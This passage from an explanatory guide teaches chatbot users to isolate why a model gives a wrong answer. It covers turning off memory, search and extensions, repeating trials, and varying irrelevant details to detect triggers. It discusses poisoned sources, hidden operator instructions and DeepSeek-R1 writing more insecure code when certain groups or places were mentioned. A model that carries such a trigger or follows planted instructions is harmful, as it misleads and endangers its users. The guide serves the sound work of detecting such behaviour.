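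| Temporary chat with memory and personalisation off | Saved memories and the user's standing instructions | One of those entries |
| Web search off | Pages found in a search | A web page |
| Another device, without browser extensions | Software that could alter messages | A malicious extension |
| The same model through its programming interface | The chatbot product's hidden instructions | Those instructions |
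| A model from another developer | The weights and the whole product | Something specific to the first chatbot |
| The same question without irrelevant details | A possible trigger | One of the details |

A new chat can still draw on memories, and a temporary chat can still use the web, so it is best to start with every source switched off and turn on one at a time. The programming interface, which lets users send the model their own instructions, is mainly an option for people who can write software.

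As with the hemlock photos, one attempt with each setting isn't enough. If a chatbot gets a question wrong half the time regardless of its memory, a user who asks once with memory on and once with it off has a one in four chance of getting a wrong answer and then a right one. That would make the memory look like the cause even though it wasn't. Ten attempts with each setting are far more informative. If nine are wrong with memory on and only one with it off, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 900 tests.

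Inspecting the sources can identify the cause, while switching them off only narrows it down. Users can read the linked pages, saved memories and connected documents, but they usually can't see the operator's instructions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published these instructions, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their leading systems. Anthropic's published text left out descriptions of the model's tools, and the sentence missing from Grok's history shows that published instructions can be incomplete in other ways.

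It also helps to ask who gains from the error. Nobody obviously profits when a chatbot recommends a 30-amp breaker instead of a 15-amp one, but a guide that omits a transfer switch may help a company sell generators. A beneficiary is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove manipulation. For example, the flaws in DeepSeek's code affected groups that the Chinese government dislikes, but the company that discovered the pattern doubts it was deliberate.

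To look for a trigger, a user can change details that are irrelevant to the right answer, one at a time, as Roach did with emojis and commas. For example, the recommended breaker should depend on the thickness of the cable, not on the name of the homeowner's employer. If changing the employer's name changes the recommendation consistently over many attempts, that is worth reporting to the developer.

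A single user would probably miss a weak trigger. Detecting a rise in insecure code from 19% to 27.2% with 80% reliability takes about 400 answers with the suspected detail and 400 without it. A programmer in Tibet who got insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 might try again without mentioning Tibet, then suspect the location if the new code was better or dismiss the idea if it was also flawed. Either result would be weak evidence, because the model wrote insecure code for about one in five requests that mentioned no place.
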